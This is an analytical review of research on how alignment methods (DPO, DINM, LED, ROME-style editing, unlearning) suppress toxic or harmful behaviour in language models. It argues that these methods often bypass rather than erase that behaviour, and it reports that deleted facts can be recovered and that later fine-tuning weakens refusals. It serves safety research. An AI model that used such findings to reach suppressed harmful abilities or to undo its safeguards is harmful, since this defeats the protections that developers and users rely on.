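The main evidence that fine-tuning bypasses harmful weights comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe gives a direction in hidden-state space, and they searched the MLP blocks for value vectors that point the same way. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting a scaled copy of one vector from the final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction affects what the model writes.

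DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic values, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). Their coefficients fell because tiny changes to many values in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, away from the keys that activate the toxic values. To check that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues made a small change to the trained model's weights. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and perplexity stayed the same.

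They suspect that DPO works this way because it penalises departures from the original model. Many tiny changes may incur a smaller penalty than a few large ones.

Lee later co-authored a study that corrected part of this account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). The team took four models without safety training and set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic value vectors to the levels they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing those vectors, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity on GPT-2 medium, 17% on Mistral, and about 3% on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

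The rest came from small shifts in coefficients throughout the MLP blocks. After DPO, 52% to 58% of the values contributed less to the toxic direction, and most of the others contributed more. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues copied the new coefficients only for the values that contributed less, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect on every model and exceeded the full effect on two.

The values again barely changed, so this still looks like a bypass. But the result counts against trying to erase toxicity by editing a small region. If the tendency to write insults depends on values throughout the model, an edit to one matrix can remove only part of it.

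### A fall of 2.72%

Wang and colleagues applied a similar probe to Mistral, measuring how closely the values in the edited matrix aligned with the toxic direction. DINM reduced this alignment by 2.72%. Fine-tuning and DPO left it almost unchanged but shifted the matrix's input vectors, which DINM did not shift at all. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that DINM erases toxicity, whereas the other methods avoid it.

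The missing shift is not evidence of erasure. On Mistral, DINM selected the last layer for all 1,350 test inputs, and an edit there leaves the first 31 layers processing a harmful request exactly as they did before. The measured shift would therefore have been zero whatever the edit had done.

The 2.72% reduction in toxicity is also very small compared with the change in behaviour, as safe answers to unfamiliar harmful inputs rose from 47% to 97%. Lee and colleagues showed that small weight changes can have large effects, so an edit to one matrix, together with DINM's added instruction, could have produced this rise. It is much less likely that the model became safe because its values were 2.72% less toxic.

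Another possible explanation comes from DINM's training loss, which has no term for removing toxic content. The simplest way to reduce that loss may be to make the model strongly favour the refusal over the harmful answer, without removing whatever produced the harmful answer.

Still, the probe result doesn't rule out that DINM erased something. An average over the whole matrix could hide larger changes in a few values. More importantly, the probe was trained on rude comments, while SafeEdit mostly tests other kinds of harm, so the probe might not classify a polite explanation of where to sell a stolen painting as toxic.

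Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning generalises poorly because it leaves toxic regions behind. Their results only partly support this. For new questions inside new attack prompts, Llama 2 gave 77.3% safe answers after DPO fine-tuning and 87.4% after DINM, but the gap on Mistral was smaller, at 91.9% and 94.5%. DPO's larger problem on Mistral was that it damaged ordinary ability, cutting the question-answering score from 51.2 to 6.1, while DINM cut it to 42.9.

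They rightly describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical. ProFS, which projects toxic directions out of a matrix, more plausibly erases something, because the edited matrix can no longer produce output in those directions, though attention and the unedited layers still can.

### Whether the edit has to be in the right place

An edit would have to locate a behaviour before it could erase it. Wang and colleagues tested their method for choosing which layer to edit by editing other layers of Mistral instead. The table gives the average share of safe answers across SafeEdit's five tests and a fluency score (higher is better).

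| Layer of Mistral edited | Safe answers | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None, without the added instruction | 46.1% | 5.34 |
| None, with the added instruction | 71.6% | 5.89 |
| 1 | 67.9% | 5.31 |
| 15 | 76.7% | 5.90 |
| 31 | 77.6% | 5.05 |
| 32, chosen by DINM | 96.6% | 4.58 |

The 67.9% that Wang and colleagues report for a random layer in their main comparison comes from layer 1 alone, the worst of the three they tried. Layers 15 and 31 did about 10 points better. On Llama 2, the gap between the random layer and the chosen one was smaller, at 80.3% versus 88.6%.

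They also conclude that edits work better the closer they are to the chosen layer, but the figures don't show a steady trend. Moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 gained less than a point, and moving it one layer further gained 19. Adjacent layers usually have similar hidden states, so if harmful behaviour were stored around layer 32, one would expect editing layer 31 to work better than it did.

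The cause is more likely to be something particular to the last layer. Its output feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so the same amount of training may have a much stronger effect there. The last layer also had the lowest fluency, so some of its lead may come from broken text that the classifier counted as safe.

On Mistral, DINM's distance measure picked the last layer for every input, so it did no better than a rule to always edit that layer. The test therefore cannot show that the measure finds the right place to edit.

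Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, compared random layers of GPT-2 XL with layers located by causal tracing, the method behind ROME. They collected 1,298 innocent-looking prompts that tended to produce toxic continuations, and applied causal tracing to the most toxic phrase in each prompt. The first six layers usually had the largest effect. The researchers then used a version of MEMIT to replace the start of the toxic continuation with a stock refusal.

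| Layers of GPT-2 XL edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers from the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Several random layers from the whole model | 28.6% | 106.1 |

The fall in toxicity to 28.6% highlighted in the abstract came from editing random layers. Editing the traced layers reduced toxicity far less and raised perplexity about as much. However, Das and colleagues saw broken text after the random edits, and a judge model rated answers from the traced edits as more coherent. As with DINM, part of the apparent gain in safety may come from damage to the model.

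Tracing looked more useful when Das and colleagues tried deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement. On 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. Deletion in random early layers left 19.4% toxic, with a perplexity of 125.9. Tracing therefore helped to limit the damage to fluency, with only slightly more toxicity. The study covers one old model and did not test whether the edits carried over to other prompts.

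The strongest evidence against relying on tracing to choose which layer to edit comes from edits to factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew, comparing how much information tracing found at a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

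Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing helps more with erasing a fact than with overwriting it, along with three other variants of the task and several editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact.

These results fit with DINM's random-layer test. The choice of layer can matter a great deal even if it has nothing to do with where the model stores the behaviour. The best layer also depends on the method. ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last, which was where DINM worked best. ROME makes its change at the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention layers remain to carry that change to the answer. DINM doesn't have this problem because it trains on the answer's own tokens.

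A comparison between layers can also mislead if the edits are not equally good. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this with edits for truthfulness in a model of 7 billion parameters. They used a probe to pick 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. With a simple edit, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also optimised edits to 24 random heads individually, and five of these matched training all the heads.

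A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a behaviour is located in the model. If DINM used the same training settings at every layer, a better-tuned edit at layer 15 might close much of the gap. LED's result for an unselected middle layer also supports this conclusion.

### Recovering deleted facts

Editing a fact out of a model can leave it recoverable. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They counted a fact as recovered if the right answer appeared among 20 candidates. By that standard, they recovered 38% of the deleted facts with access to the model's internals and 29% through prompts alone.

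A stricter form of editing reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 2.4%. It was less effective against attacks it was not designed to stop, and no defence worked against every attack. A defence against the prompt-only attack failed unless the edit was aggressive enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

The percentages do not apply directly to safety edits. Twenty guesses is a generous allowance when the answer is one word, such as a country, but nobody would arrive at a usable set of harmful instructions that way. However, a single fact is easier to delete because the editor knows exactly what to remove, whereas a safety edit is meant to cover requests that nobody has written yet.

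Zhao and colleagues cite this work to explain why LED does not try to erase the harmful content of late layers. They argue that even with a complete list of the prompts that elicit this content, new methods might still retrieve it. LED is therefore designed to bypass the content, and its results on Mistral show that a defence can perform well against test prompts without removing the underlying ability.

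An edit that bypasses harmful behaviour may leave it reachable by another route. The October 2026 rescaling edit, for example, failed on two of four models in conversations that already contained a lie. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers where a model first looks up a fact, because knowledge that has already entered the hidden states may remain available by other means. If that is right, DINM's edit to Mistral's last layer is poorly placed for lasting removal, however well it changes the answers.

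### Whether the protection survives later training

Later training is a harder test than a new prompt, and it can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened Llama 2's trained refusals. Ministral's loss of protection over ten successive DINM edits suggests that an edit to a few layers could be just as fragile.

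The most detailed evidence on durability concerns personal data. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created models in which they knew where the information was stored. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove some of the people's details while keeping the rest.

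Each removal method received a score for whether it had changed the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of the removal than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored above 0.515. A method that was given the correct set scored 0.915.

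Further fine-tuning on other people's details brought back many of the removed email addresses. AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME and MEMIT, was among the least durable methods. SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers without first locating them, held up better. The method that targeted the correct weights leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting erases the information, while imprecise methods only hide it.

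The link between precision and durability is less certain than that suggests. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the method that was given the right weights. AlphaEdit had also removed the least data, so some of what appeared to be recovered had probably never been removed. And the researchers scattered each group's data across random weights, which made it unusually hard for an editing method to find. Ordinary training may store information in a more orderly way or, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, spread it so widely that no small set of weights is the right one.

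These results suggest that a safety edit could pass every test at first and still fail after a customer fine-tunes the model. They don't show how often this would happen, because refusing a request is a different behaviour from recalling an address. A more direct test would fine-tune models edited with DINM or LED on harmless data, then repeat the original attacks and count broken answers as failures.

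How cleanly knowledge can be removed from a model also depends on what else the model uses it for. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same three removal methods on different models, using the same data. Models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Harmful requests are a difficult case by this measure because they draw on knowledge that harmless requests also need. For example, a model needs to know how dealers work and what buyers ask for whether it is explaining how to sell a stolen painting or how to sell one honestly, and nearly everything else it needs for the first task is also needed for the second.
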